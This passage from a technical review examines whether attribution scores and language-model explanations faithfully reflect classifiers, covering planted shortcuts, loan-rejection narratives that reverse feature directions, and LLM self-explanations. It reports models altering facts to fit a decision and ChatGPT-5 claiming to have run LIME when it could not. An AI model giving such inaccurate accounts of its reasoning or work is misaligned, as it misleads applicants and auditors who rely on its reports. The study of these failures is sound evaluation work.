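The classifiers depended on particular pixels that Grad-CAM had missed. Jia and colleagues found this with RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records the classifier's output. They blanked out pixels from the highest-scoring down and averaged the classifier's remaining confidence, so a lower figure is better. The average was 0.091 and 0.130 with RISE's scores, compared with 0.486 and 0.544 with Grad-CAM's. A screener with these Grad-CAM heatmaps would probably report, wrongly, that the classifiers relied on an empty corner.

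However, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM for both kinds of network on a second dataset, which contains photographs of industrial products, so it is not a general remedy. The test's results also depend on its settings. When the researchers blurred the wafer pixels instead of blanking them out, the ranking of the networks' usual heatmaps changed, and a vision transformer's fell from first to third of four.

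Explanations that use named concepts can also mislead. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), researchers planted a shortcut at four rates and expected the scores for real concepts to shrink as the classifier relied less on those concepts. One method's scores on CelebA portraits grew instead, with a correlation of −0.84 between score size and accuracy on clean images. On another dataset, the correlation was −0.28 and not significant.

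### How stable word scores are

Less work of this kind has been done on text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a word as a shortcut, verify that the classifier uses it, and check whether attribution methods rank it near the top. Adebayo and colleagues report that the results depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticizes such tests for covering only extreme cases.

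Even without a planted fault, an auditor can check whether minor edits to the text change the scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for 64,800 cases in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They compared two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, which classify a representation of the whole text, with four decoder models from the Qwen and Llama families, which receive the task as a prompt and generate text. They scored each word by how much removing it lowered the predicted label's probability. They then altered the text and counted how often a different word scored highest.

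| Change to the text | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Reordering nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |
| All changes, including typos | 0.470 | 0.125 |

Zhang and colleagues report that BERT kept its label in 99.2% of cases and RoBERTa in all of them, so changes in the top word usually came without a change in label. The problem was worst on the IMDB film reviews, with rates of 0.590 and 0.607. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu used a smaller version of BERT on the same collection, so the top word in any one of their explanations may be partly accidental. On 180 short reviews with BERT, LIME's top word changed in 74.4% of cases, compared with 58.9% for word removal.

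Longer lists are more stable. The overlap between the encoders' top five words before and after a change averaged about 0.61, or nearly four shared words out of five. On film reviews, the number of shared words was closer to three.

Some of the instability comes from the size of the edits. The researchers altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the words or characters, and changing every fifth character damages most of the words in a review. The published formula also identifies the top word by its position. If the program does the same, deleting an early word shifts the position of every later word, which counts as a change even when the top word is the same. Translation rewrites the whole text, so this should inflate its rate too, and the low rate is hard to explain.

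The decoders' stability may be partly an artefact of tie-breaking. When several words tie, Zhang and colleagues pick the leftmost. If a classifier is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged, all the words tie, the first word is picked both times, and an explanation with no information counts as perfectly stable. They considered the effect of high confidence, but their check kept only cases where the label stayed the same, which doesn't rule out this artefact.

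Stability is a weak sign of faithfulness. The DenseNet121's wafer heatmaps had an average similarity of 0.891 after small rotations, shifts and noise, probably because they did not depend on the wafer. A developer can also build a classifier so that its attributions look harmless.

### When attributions exposed the fault

Attributions have exposed planted faults when the image the auditor saw contained the shortcut in a definite place. Examples include the hospital tag, the backdoor triggers, and the snow behind the wolves, which Ribeiro and colleagues' students learned to spot. In the audio experiments, laughter was clearly identifiable, but wind appeared only as "Continuous Sound". These conditions are not met by a blurred background, which covers much of the picture, or by a missing class, which leaves nothing to highlight.

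The most convincing successes also varied the classifier while keeping the test images the same. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a training set had a coloured patch in the corner. The researchers pasted the same patch onto test pictures of ships and counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. The share rose as the patch became more common in training. The patch's eye-catching appearance alone can't explain the rise, because the patch looked the same every time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes comparison part of the audit. It ranks the regions of an image by their scores across a whole dataset and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between three models.

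A screener that reads one record at a time has no second classifier to compare, but it reads far more records than the people in these studies did. Many of those records will contain a shortcut that is common in the data, like "Posting" in the newsgroup messages, though there may be none with a backdoor trigger that only the attacker uses. If the screener flags a suspicious tag or word, an auditor can add it to inputs from other classes and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their own classifiers.

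## Credit applications: when the written explanation contradicts the scores

In most countries, a lender that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant why. A narrative written from attribution scores can give the reasons in plain language, but it may state the opposite of what the scores show. Pratama and Tseng (2026) document such a case in a system they built, in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*.

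### From a loan application to a paragraph

Their classifier predicts whether a borrower will default. They used a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications, 21.8% of which ended in default. The classifier is a stacked ensemble, in which four tree-based models and a neural network each estimate the probability of default and a much smaller network combines the five estimates. On 6,517 test applications it reached an AUC of 0.9539, compared with 0.9396 for a random forest, the best single model. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the ensemble missed 364 of 1,422 defaults, only six fewer than the random forest.

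Pratama and Tseng then calculated SHAP scores for 100 test applications and LIME scores for 50. They rescaled both sets to a common range, averaged them, and put the four features with the largest averages into a prompt for phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft released in 2023. They chose it because it runs on the same ordinary hardware as the classifier.

For each of these four features, which they call drivers, the prompt included a description in words of whether it increased or decreased the risk, followed by its signed score. The prompt also included the predicted probability, a risk band and the applicant's details. Two more lists gave the five most important features overall and the three to which the output was most sensitive, but not whether each increased or decreased the risk.

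Pratama and Tseng describe their prompt as tightly constrained, with an instruction that phi-2 translate the scores and not infer anything. The template they print has no such instruction. It asks for a comparison with typical cases and a recommendation, neither of which is in the four scores.

The averaging step is also unclear. The researchers describe a rescaling that puts every score between 0 and 1, so it can't produce the negative scores in the prompt. The signs presumably came from SHAP or LIME separately, but the researchers don't explain which method's sign they used when the two disagreed.

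### The sign-and-membership check

Pratama and Tseng propose three tests for a finished narrative. Let $D$ be the set of drivers in the prompt, where feature $j$ has the score $a_j$. Let $N$ be the set of features that the narrative names, with $d_j = +1$ if it claims that feature $j$ raised the risk and $d_j = -1$ if it claims the opposite. The check then works like this:

1. Extract: list the features in $N$ and their claimed directions.
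2. Membership: confirm that every feature in $N$ is also in $D$.
3. Direction: confirm that $d_j = \operatorname{sign}(a_j)$ for every feature in $N$.
4. Coverage: confirm that $N$ includes the driver with the largest $|a_j|$.
5. Decide: release the narrative if it passes, and otherwise send a fixed template filled in from the scores.

They applied the tests to the worked example that comes with their code. The applicant is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 and wants to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The classifier put the probability of default at 94%. In phi-2's narrative, the risk is high "due to their age, income, and home ownership status", and the venture increases it further.

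| Feature | Score | Narrative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | not mentioned | fails coverage |
| Renting | +0.1179 | raises risk | passes |
| Venture loan | −0.0720 | raises risk | fails direction |
| Income | −0.0569 | raises risk | fails direction |
| Age | −0.0092 | raises risk | fails direction and membership |

The narrative therefore gives the wrong direction for three of the four features it names, and it omits the most important driver. Pratama and Tseng write at one point that phi-2 inverted three of the four drivers it was given, which can't be right because age was not a driver.

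The prompt may not have given a direction for income either. The researchers list six features for this case (the sixth is another home-ownership category), but the prompt has room for only four. The list seems to be in descending order of score, which would put income fifth. Phi-2 would still have received the applicant's income among the personal details, and probably in the lists of important and sensitive features. If so, the narrative would contradict a supplied direction only once, for the venture loan, and its claims about income and age would be guesses.

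The check can't detect one oddity in the scores. This applicant wants to borrow a full year's income, and the ratio of loan to income was the most important feature across the 100 cases, yet it is not among the six. Loan amount may have received the ratio's credit, since the two usually rise together. A screener that read the record should at least flag the omission.

### What the diagnosis explains

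Pratama and Tseng trace the failure partly to weaknesses in the scores. SHAP and LIME share eight of their ten most important features but put them in different orders. The researchers measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of features:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $n$ is the number of features. Eight features make 28 pairs, so the reported value of 0.43 corresponds to 20 pairs in the same order and 8 in opposite orders. Two random orderings would give a value at least this far from zero 18% of the time. Agreement matters most for an explanation at the top of the list, but only one feature appears in both top threes. Owning a home, which LIME ranks first, is eleventh under SHAP. Some of the difference may be due to the samples, since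 LIME covered half as many applications.

The second weakness concerns income, whose SHAP score had the more common sign in only 53% of the 100 cases. Pratama and Tseng compare this to a coin flip and take it as evidence that statements about the direction of income's effect are unreliable, though they allow that some of the variation is legitimate.

But a reliable score could produce the same figure. Suppose that a higher income always lowers the predicted risk. SHAP compares each applicant with a background sample, so people with above-average incomes would get negative scores and people with below-average incomes positive ones. The split could easily be close to half and half. Testing whether the sign is unstable would require recalculating the score for the same applicant several times with different background samples.

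Finally, the top four drivers carry 72.3% of the total size of an average case's scores, so more than a quarter never reaches phi-2.

These measurements show that the scores are uncertain evidence about the classifier. The score for age is so small (−0.0092) that phi-2's claim about age could even be right by accident. But the measurements don't explain why phi-2 got the venture loan wrong. The prompt stated that the loan decreased the risk, and phi-2 could have copied that statement. It didn't have to add up any scores, whereas ChatGPT made mistakes when it added up the scores of words in film reviews. The prompt also didn't include LIME's disagreement with SHAP or other applicants' incomes.

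Pratama and Tseng's other, more direct suggestion is that phi-2's general beliefs about lending, such as the belief that ventures are speculative, overrode the scores. This fits what phi-2 wrote about the venture loan but not what it wrote about income. If $92,000 counts as a high income, the belief that high incomes are safe would have led phi-2 to the correct direction.

A simpler explanation that fits all three errors is that the prompt gave the risk level as high and phi-2 listed the applicant's characteristics as reasons for it. In 86% of the sign errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found, the language model likewise presented a favourable feature as a reason for an unfavourable decision. Pratama and Tseng could test this explanation by reversing the directions in the prompt and running phi-2 again. If the narrative stayed the same, phi-2 was not using the directions.

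### How often stronger models make these errors

One failure in one trial is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 100%. Pratama and Tseng say they have not estimated a rate, and they recommend testing several hundred narratives next. The trial also used a small model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about how larger models behave.

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide better figures, based on 400 decisions per language model, including 100 rejected loan applications from a German dataset. The table shows the percentage of statements that were wrong.

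| Model | Direction, German loans | Direction, all decisions | Rank, all decisions | Value, all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 19.0 | 10.3 | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| ministral-14b | 32.2 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 7.1 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 39.5 | 28.8 | 27.5 | 4.5 |

Each narrative covered three features, so even the best model's 2.0% error rate means about six wrong directions per 100 rejected loan applicants, compared with about 22 for gpt-4.1.

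The loan applications were difficult to describe because three facts that sound bad had counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". The model gpt-4o-mini never described these correctly, while the two best models did so 80% to 94% of the time.

The two small models presented 51% to 59% of favourable features as unfavourable, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6. Given these rates, phi-2's errors are unsurprising. Some models also changed the facts to fit the decision. For example, gpt-4o-mini wrote that employees with outside job offers "have had limited external offers".

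Such errors can fall unevenly on different groups. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, and the model described the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. In a similar comparison between younger and older employees, changing the stated age hardly affected the errors, so the cause was the experience itself and not the model's response to the group. Neither claude-sonnet-4-6 nor gpt-4.1 had significant differences of this kind.

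Other studies also found that strong models can restate scores fairly well. In the DeepSeek-V3 narratives that He and Martens started from, 10.0% of ranks, 4.2% of directions and 1.0% of values were wrong. (Swapping two features counts as two rank errors.) GPT-5 then revised the narratives twice, under a rule that spelled out each correction. By its own check, no wrong directions or values remained, though 3.2% of ranks were still wrong. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied loans from the lending company LendingClub in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They found that GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably reproduced a ranking of features when the prompt was tightly controlled.

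### Checking a narrative by program

Someone who reads only the narrative is unlikely to catch these errors. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) reports that language models wrote coherent explanations without attribution scores. Adding SHAP or LIME scores improved only one of the measured qualities, relevance to experts, and only slightly. The judges were also language models, but the result suggests that a fluent explanation is not evidence that the model used the scores.

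Pratama and Tseng's claim that their tests need no language model and take microseconds is true of the comparisons in steps 2 to 4, but not of the extraction in step 1. A program has to recognise that "home ownership status" refers to renting, and that "high due to" means that a feature raised the risk. He and Martens used a language model for this step, and so did Van den Bulck and colleagues, who chose a Grok model that had written none of the narratives. They checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 entirely right.

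Missing an error in a narrative is the more dangerous mistake. To test for this, *How good is my story?* shuffled the SHAP scores among the features before a language model wrote about them. Using the extraction step, it flagged every resulting narrative. This is encouraging, but shuffling usually produces several errors, and catching any one of them was enough to flag the narrative. An otherwise accurate paragraph with a single wrong direction would be a harder test.

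Vague wording in the narratives causes many of the false alarms. For example, readers can't tell whether a feature with a "slight" effect ranks above one with a "minor" effect. He and Martens had five language models extract the claims and vote on them. This reduced the number of failures but left 18, and in 4 of those, none of the five models was right.

Editing for style can also introduce errors. When He and Martens added a language model that suggested ways to make the text flow better, the number of unfaithful narratives left after revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 9 to 28 out of 100. Some suggestions changed the order of features by grouping similar ones, and others reversed a feature's direction to fit common sense. It therefore makes sense to run the check after all other edits.

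A second language model can also judge the whole narrative against the scores, without a separate extraction step. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* with three open models, which made errors in 22% to 41% of their explanations. In the best pairing, gpt-oss:20b wrote the explanations and qwen3:30b checked them. The researchers judged 209 of the 940 explanations to be wrong. According to their table, qwen3:30b rejected 182 of those 209, along with 18 correct ones, although their text gives the number blocked as 164. Of the explanations it accepted, 3.6% were wrong.

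Results depend heavily on the choice of checker. On the same 940 explanations, deepseek-r1:14b rejected only 9 of the 209 wrong ones. Its accuracy was still 76%, because most of the explanations were correct and it accepted nearly everything. Three of the study's five tasks concerned the importance of features across a whole dataset, so the study is a weaker test of whether a checker can detect when an explanation gets the direction of a feature's effect wrong for one applicant.

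### A more reliable reference

All of these checks treat the attribution scores as the correct answer. Gross and Spieker (2026) instead use an exact reference in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. They study language models that explain the choices of an automated decision-maker, such as a program that crosses a slippery grid without falling into a hole. A model checker is a program that works through every possible state of such a system. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it calculates $Q(s,a)$, the probability of reaching the goal if the decision-maker takes that action and then makes the best possible choices. When a language model says which action is best, its answer is correct only if no other action has a higher $Q(s,a)$.

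Gross and Spieker asked up to ten kinds of question in each of seven small environments. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.85 out of 1, Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.70 and random answers averaged 0.51. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored 0.43, worse than random, partly because the researchers had selected difficult cases. Qwen3.5's scores ranged from 0.99 on a well-known river-crossing puzzle to 0.59 on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53.

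In these tests, the language models gave short structured answers about the environment. The tests did not involve attributions or free-form narratives. A model that answers correctly might still misdescribe why a particular program acted as it did. Gross and Spieker regard correct answers as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

A program can test some claims in a written explanation by running the classifier, although nobody can check every possible loan application. To test the claim that a smaller loan would have lowered the risk, the program can halve the loan amount, update the loan-to-income ratio, and compare the new prediction with the original. The claim "Your income raised the risk" is harder to test because it doesn't specify another income for comparison.

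A claim can be true of the classifier and still mislead an applicant about the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's ensemble, a previous default ranks sixteenth out of 17 features, apparently because the lender's loan grade already reflects it. A narrative based on the top four features would mention the grade and leave out the default that had lowered it.

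## Language models that supply the attributions themselves

SHAP and LIME run the classifier repeatedly on altered copies of one input. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing SHAP scores for one loan application with 21 features takes about 440 model calls, even with a fast version of the method. Asking a language model which features mattered would be much simpler. Researchers have tried this both with language models that explain another classifier's predictions, as an audit requires, and with language models that explain their own. A model that explains its own prediction might have some access to how it arrived there, so success at one task wouldn't guarantee success at the other.

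### GPT-4o as an explainer of a medical classifier

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at McMaster University used GPT-4o to explain a classifier that labels medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. The classifier is BioLinkBERT, a biomedical variant of BERT. The researchers chose 200 studies spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, so many were hard cases. The classifier was right on 70.5% of the 200, compared with 87.9% of its full validation set.

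GPT-4o could mask any tokens (words or fragments of words) and receive the classifier's new output. For each study it went through these steps:

1. Define: say what "importance" means.
2. Mask singly: hide each token in turn and note the new probability.
3. Mask in groups: over ten rounds, choose 10 to 30 combinations per round in the light of earlier results.
4. Redefine: revise the definition if necessary.
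5. Score: give every token a signed score, 20 tokens at a time, with all the masking results still in the prompt.

GPT-4o saw the tokens and the criteria that human appraisers use in one version, and only the tokens' position numbers in the other. The researchers compared both versions with integrated gradients and with a form of SHAP that scores tokens in groups to save time.

To measure faithfulness, they masked the top-scoring tokens cumulatively and averaged the change in the probability of "rigorous":

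$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K_p+K_n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K_p}\bigl[P(x)-P(x_{+i})\bigr]+\sum_{j=1}^{K_n}\bigl[P(x_{-j})-P(x)\bigr]\right)$$

Here $x_{+i}$ is the text without its $i$ most positive tokens, $x_{-j}$ is the text without its $j$ most negative ones, and $K_p$ and $K_n$ are the numbers of positive and negative tokens. Masking positive tokens should lower the probability and masking negative ones should raise it, so a higher AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) is better.

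| Method | All tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, tokens shown | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did far worse than both established methods. Masking the tokens it scored as negative lowered the probability instead of raising it. The researchers checked whether GPT-4o had reversed its signs, but flipping them made the overall scores worse (−0.019 and −0.028).

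The scores may have been close to random. The classifier gives an empty text only an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, so masking almost any tokens will tend to lower the probability. The researchers don't report a random ordering for comparison, so it is unclear whether 0.025 is better than chance.

This failure is strange because GPT-4o had the information it needed. It had defined importance as the change in predicted probability, and step 2 had given it that change for every token. A few lines of code could have copied those changes into a list of scores. The studies averaged about 400 tokens each, and GPT-4o evidently couldn't keep track of that many results. Language models had similar trouble adding up word scores for film reviews.

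GPT-4o didn't save any classifier queries either. It tried roughly 500 to 700 masked versions of an average study, while SHAP needed 86 for a text of 512 tokens. It was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per study. At that price, running it on the 50,000 film reviews in the IMDB collection would cost about $50,000.

Both versions of GPT-4o scored "pilot" as a sign of rigour, although the human criteria, SHAP and integrated gradients all count it against a study. One version had seen only position numbers and couldn't have known that the word was there, so a mistaken belief about pilot studies can't explain its score. Showing GPT-4o the tokens hardly changed its AOPC. The correlation between SHAP's and integrated gradients' scores was 0.367, while GPT-4o's scores had essentially no correlation with either.

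The researchers tested one model from November 2024, with one prompting strategy and no worked examples. A newer model that can write and run code might do much better, though it would then be running an ordinary attribution method.

Skipping the queries altogether doesn't seem to work well either. Geng and colleagues asked three language models to rank the features that mattered in LendingClub loans without giving them a reference ranking. For one of the two classifiers, a logistic regression, they could calculate the exact ranking by multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value for that feature. Agreement with the reference rankings was generally low, although the same language models had copied a supplied ranking almost perfectly. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved agreement for the logistic regression, but not consistently for XGBoost, a tree-based classifier in which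 a feature's effect can depend on the others.

### When the model explains its own answer

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied language models that explain their own decisions. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether two shop listings are for the same camera. They gave ten datasets of record pairs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA 3.1 8B. Three of the datasets were newly invented, so the models could not have seen them in training.

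In a single reply, each model predicted whether the records matched, scored every field or word for its contribution to the prediction, and edited the records in a way that should reverse it. The three prompts were a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with ten worked examples.

Teofili and colleagues tested the scores by removing between 10% and 90% of the features, highest-scoring first, and measuring F1, which combines precision and recall, at each stage. Their faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve. Unlike with AOPC, lower is better, because F1 should fall quickly once the important features are gone. The table gives averages over the ten datasets.

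| Model | Fields, plain prompt | Fields, with examples | Words, plain prompt | Words, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Methods that query the model on altered records, including a relative of LIME, generally scored below 0.1, so the models' own attribution scores were less faithful.

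The edits allow a more direct check. Between 79% and 83% of Claude's field edits reversed its answer when the researchers tried them, so about one time in five Claude was wrong about what would change its own prediction. (The published field-level figures for ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA are identical in all 30 cells, presumably because of a copying error.)

The scores also depended on the prompt. Kendall's tau between Claude's field rankings under different prompts averaged 0.31 to 0.37, so about a third of field pairs changed order from one prompt to another. ChatGPT-5's rankings were more consistent, averaging 0.61 to 0.66.

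Teofili and colleagues also asked each model 20 times how it had calculated its scores. Claude described a rule of thumb, in which fields that differ between the records get positive scores and fields that agree get negative ones, and said that it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually said that it had run LIME, and quoted the method's weighting formula, but several of its answers called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". LIME needs many separate runs of the model, so ChatGPT-5 could not have run it within one reply. LLaMA's explanations varied widely from one record to the next.

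The most worrying result for an audit is that, with the plain and step-by-step prompts, Claude's faithfulness score was nearly 0.5 worse when its answer was wrong than when it was right. Worked examples reduced the gap to 0.09, and the other two models had almost none. However, the score is hard to interpret for wrong answers. If F1 starts low because the predictions are wrong, removing the features responsible could raise it, making a faithful explanation look unfaithful. The query-based methods had almost no gap, which suggests that the researchers allowed for this, but they don't explain how.

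Researchers also disagree about how to test self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and that self-explanations do this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that self-explanations are faithful but also calls the existing tests unsuitable, partly because a language model's output is sensitive to its prompt. Asking for an explanation can even make the model's predictions worse. Some of the disagreement between Claude's rankings may therefore reflect real differences in how it handled the three prompts.

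A rough guess at the important features can still save work. Teofili and colleagues' method, Ellmer, collects the features that a model names most often under the three prompts, then runs a query-based method on only those. Its explanations were nearly as faithful as those from a full search and used a tenth to a hundredth as many tokens. An auditor could similarly ask a language model for suspicious words and delete only those from the classifier's input. But the language model might miss a shortcut that nobody would expect, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup messages.

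### Directions that follow the feature's name

Teofili and colleagues tested how models rank features, while AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues tested whether four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters could identify the direction of a feature's effect. The models predicted bankruptcies among Polish companies, loan repayments, and the expiry of financial licences in Hong Kong. The researchers calculated SHAP scores for 250 cases from each dataset and correlated each feature's scores with its values. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral.

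A separate prompt named a feature and asked the model whether that feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how often the answer agreed with the model's own SHAP scores, averaged over the three datasets. Guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Direction only | Direction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
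| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

With only 47 features, the results for Mistral and Qwen are indistinguishable from guessing. Gemma did better than chance, but it got the direction wrong for 20 of the 47 features even when it gave a reason.

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models' answers follow "lexical priors", the associations of words such as "profit" or "liabilities" in the features' names. This is plausible, since the prompt gave the models little other information, but the researchers didn't test it by disguising the names, which they list as a possible remedy.

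The wording of the question may also have lowered agreement. It was about a feature's impact on the classification task, not how the model itself used the feature, so an answer could be correct about the real world and still contradict the model's SHAP scores. The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy data, the positive class is bankruptcy, but an answer that calls healthy profits "positive" may mean that they are good for the company. In the loan repayment data, the positive class is the good outcome, so both meanings lead to the same answer. When the models gave reasons, agreement averaged 52% for loan repayment, compared with 36% for bankruptcy.

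*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by an overlapping team, used the same loan data, so it isn't independent evidence. The researchers asked the models more clearly whether a feature would affect the application positively or negatively. In all three language models' answers, a high ratio of debt to income counted against repayment. Their SHAP scores were mostly consistent with this, except that very high ratios raised Gemma's predicted chance of repayment.

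The same study compares the language models with LightGBM, a tree-based classifier trained on the loans. LightGBM predicted better, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.61 to 0.67 for the language models. It also treated a higher interest rate as a sign that the borrower would repay, while all three language models treated it as a sign of default. Most people would expect the language models' reading, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. But LightGBM was also given each loan's sub-grade, which already reflects most of that risk, so the interest rate may have added different information. SHAP may also have divided the attribution oddly between these two features, which are usually correlated.

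### Evidence for and evidence against

Written reasons can also mislead by omission. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label 25,000 IMDB film reviews, 7,458 AG News articles and 70,000 short descriptions from WikiOntology, which sorts things into 15 types such as albums and companies. The model also explained each label, and Patil recorded which words from the text each explanation mentioned.

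Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same datasets to decide which words were evidence. Each word's contribution was its frequency-based weight in the text multiplied by its coefficient for the class. For each text, he took the five words that contributed most to the class and the five that counted most against it. The table shows the share of these words that DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned, with logistic regression as the linear classifier.

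| Dataset | Correct answers: for | Correct answers: against | Wrong answers: for | Wrong answers: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 0.515 | 0.120 | 0.302 | 0.211 |
| AG News | 0.534 | 0.154 | 0.472 | 0.247 |
| IMDB | 0.277 | 0.130 | 0.212 | 0.198 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned supporting words two to four times as often as contrary ones. The gap narrowed when it was wrong, and with a support vector machine, a different linear classifier, it reversed for film reviews (0.188 supporting, 0.205 contrary). Patil calls this difference between right and wrong answers an "asymmetry" and takes it as a sign that the explanations depend on evidence in the text and aren't purely invented afterwards.

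DeepSeek-R1 may cite whatever favours the label it chose, whether its answer is right or wrong, and this could explain the reversal. In Patil's detailed account, "for" and "against" refer to the class that the linear classifier predicted, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's answer. Suppose that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls a review positive and the linear classifier rightly calls it negative. If DeepSeek-R1 cites the word "wonderful" to support its answer, the word counts as evidence against, because it weighs against the linear classifier's prediction.

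Part of the gap for correct answers is natural, because a glowing review contains few strong words against it. Patil also used a linear classifier to identify the supporting and contrary words, so DeepSeek-R1 may not have relied on them. He tested this on AG News by deleting words. Accuracy was 85.4% after random deletions, 84.8% without the supporting words and 87.7% without the contrary ones. The contrary words therefore seem to affect DeepSeek-R1, although its explanations rarely mention them. But deleting them also makes the remaining text favour the linear classifier's answer more, which could explain some of the improvement.

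### What a screener expects to see

None of these studies gave a language model finished attribution scores and counted its flags, so applying their results to a screener is an inference. A screener relies on its expectations to flag "Tuesday" as odd. When the data contradict those expectations, they will probably cause it to flag a classifier that has learned a true pattern.

For example, a screener would have reason to flag a loan application where LightGBM counts a high interest rate in favour of repayment, and an auditor would want to know about it. But if high rates really do predict repayment, the screener will raise the same false alarm on many applications, and the number of flags will make its mistake look like strong evidence against the classifier. The screener is less likely to flag a classifier that is wrong in a conventional way, because nothing in its scores looks odd.

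The screener's reasons may not reveal the problem. If it cites evidence as DeepSeek-R1 did, it will mention the scores that support its verdict and leave out most of the others. Claude similarly explained film reviews by citing the words that fitted the sentiment it had read in them. An auditor could use a separate call to ask for the best case against each flag.

Disguising the feature names would be more useful to an auditor as a test than as the remedy AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues propose. A screener that sees only "feature 4" can't flag "Tuesday" as odd, but if a flag disappears when "interest rate" becomes "feature 4", the name caused the flag. The auditor can then use the loan data to compare repayment at different interest rates within a single sub-grade.

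## A language model's verdicts measured against human judgement

A screener sorts records into flagged and unflagged, so an auditor can score it like any other classifier. She first needs people to check a sample of records without seeing the flags. Precision and recall apply here as they did for the film classifier. Precision is now the share of flagged records that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty records that the screener flagged. Reviewers waste time on sound records if precision is low, and they miss errors in the data if recall is low.

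Simple agreement with the human labels can mislead when faults are rare. If 5 records in 100 are faulty, a screener that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of records on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0, which is what the silent screener gets.

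### A judge of database queries

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, measured a language model's verdicts against human judgement in a working system that turns plain-English questions into SQL database queries. The model, gpt-4o-mini, judged whether each query faithfully answered its question. It was given the question, the query, a description of the database and the first ten rows of the result, but no attributions. Its task was still similar to a screener's, because it had to decide whether the parts of a record fit together.

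The audit began when analysts noticed that the judge was rejecting plausible queries for reasons that fell apart on a closer look. Two of the researchers then labelled 234 question–query pairs, drawn mainly from those the judge had flagged. The published error rates correspond to these counts:

| | Judge flagged | Judge passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: unfaithful | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Researchers: faithful | 148 | 44 | 192 |
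| Total | 184 | 50 | 234 |

The judge and the researchers agreed on 36 + 44 = 80 pairs, so $p_o$ = 80/234 = 0.342. The agreement expected by chance is

$$p_e = \frac{184 \times 42 + 50 \times 192}{234^2} = 0.316$$

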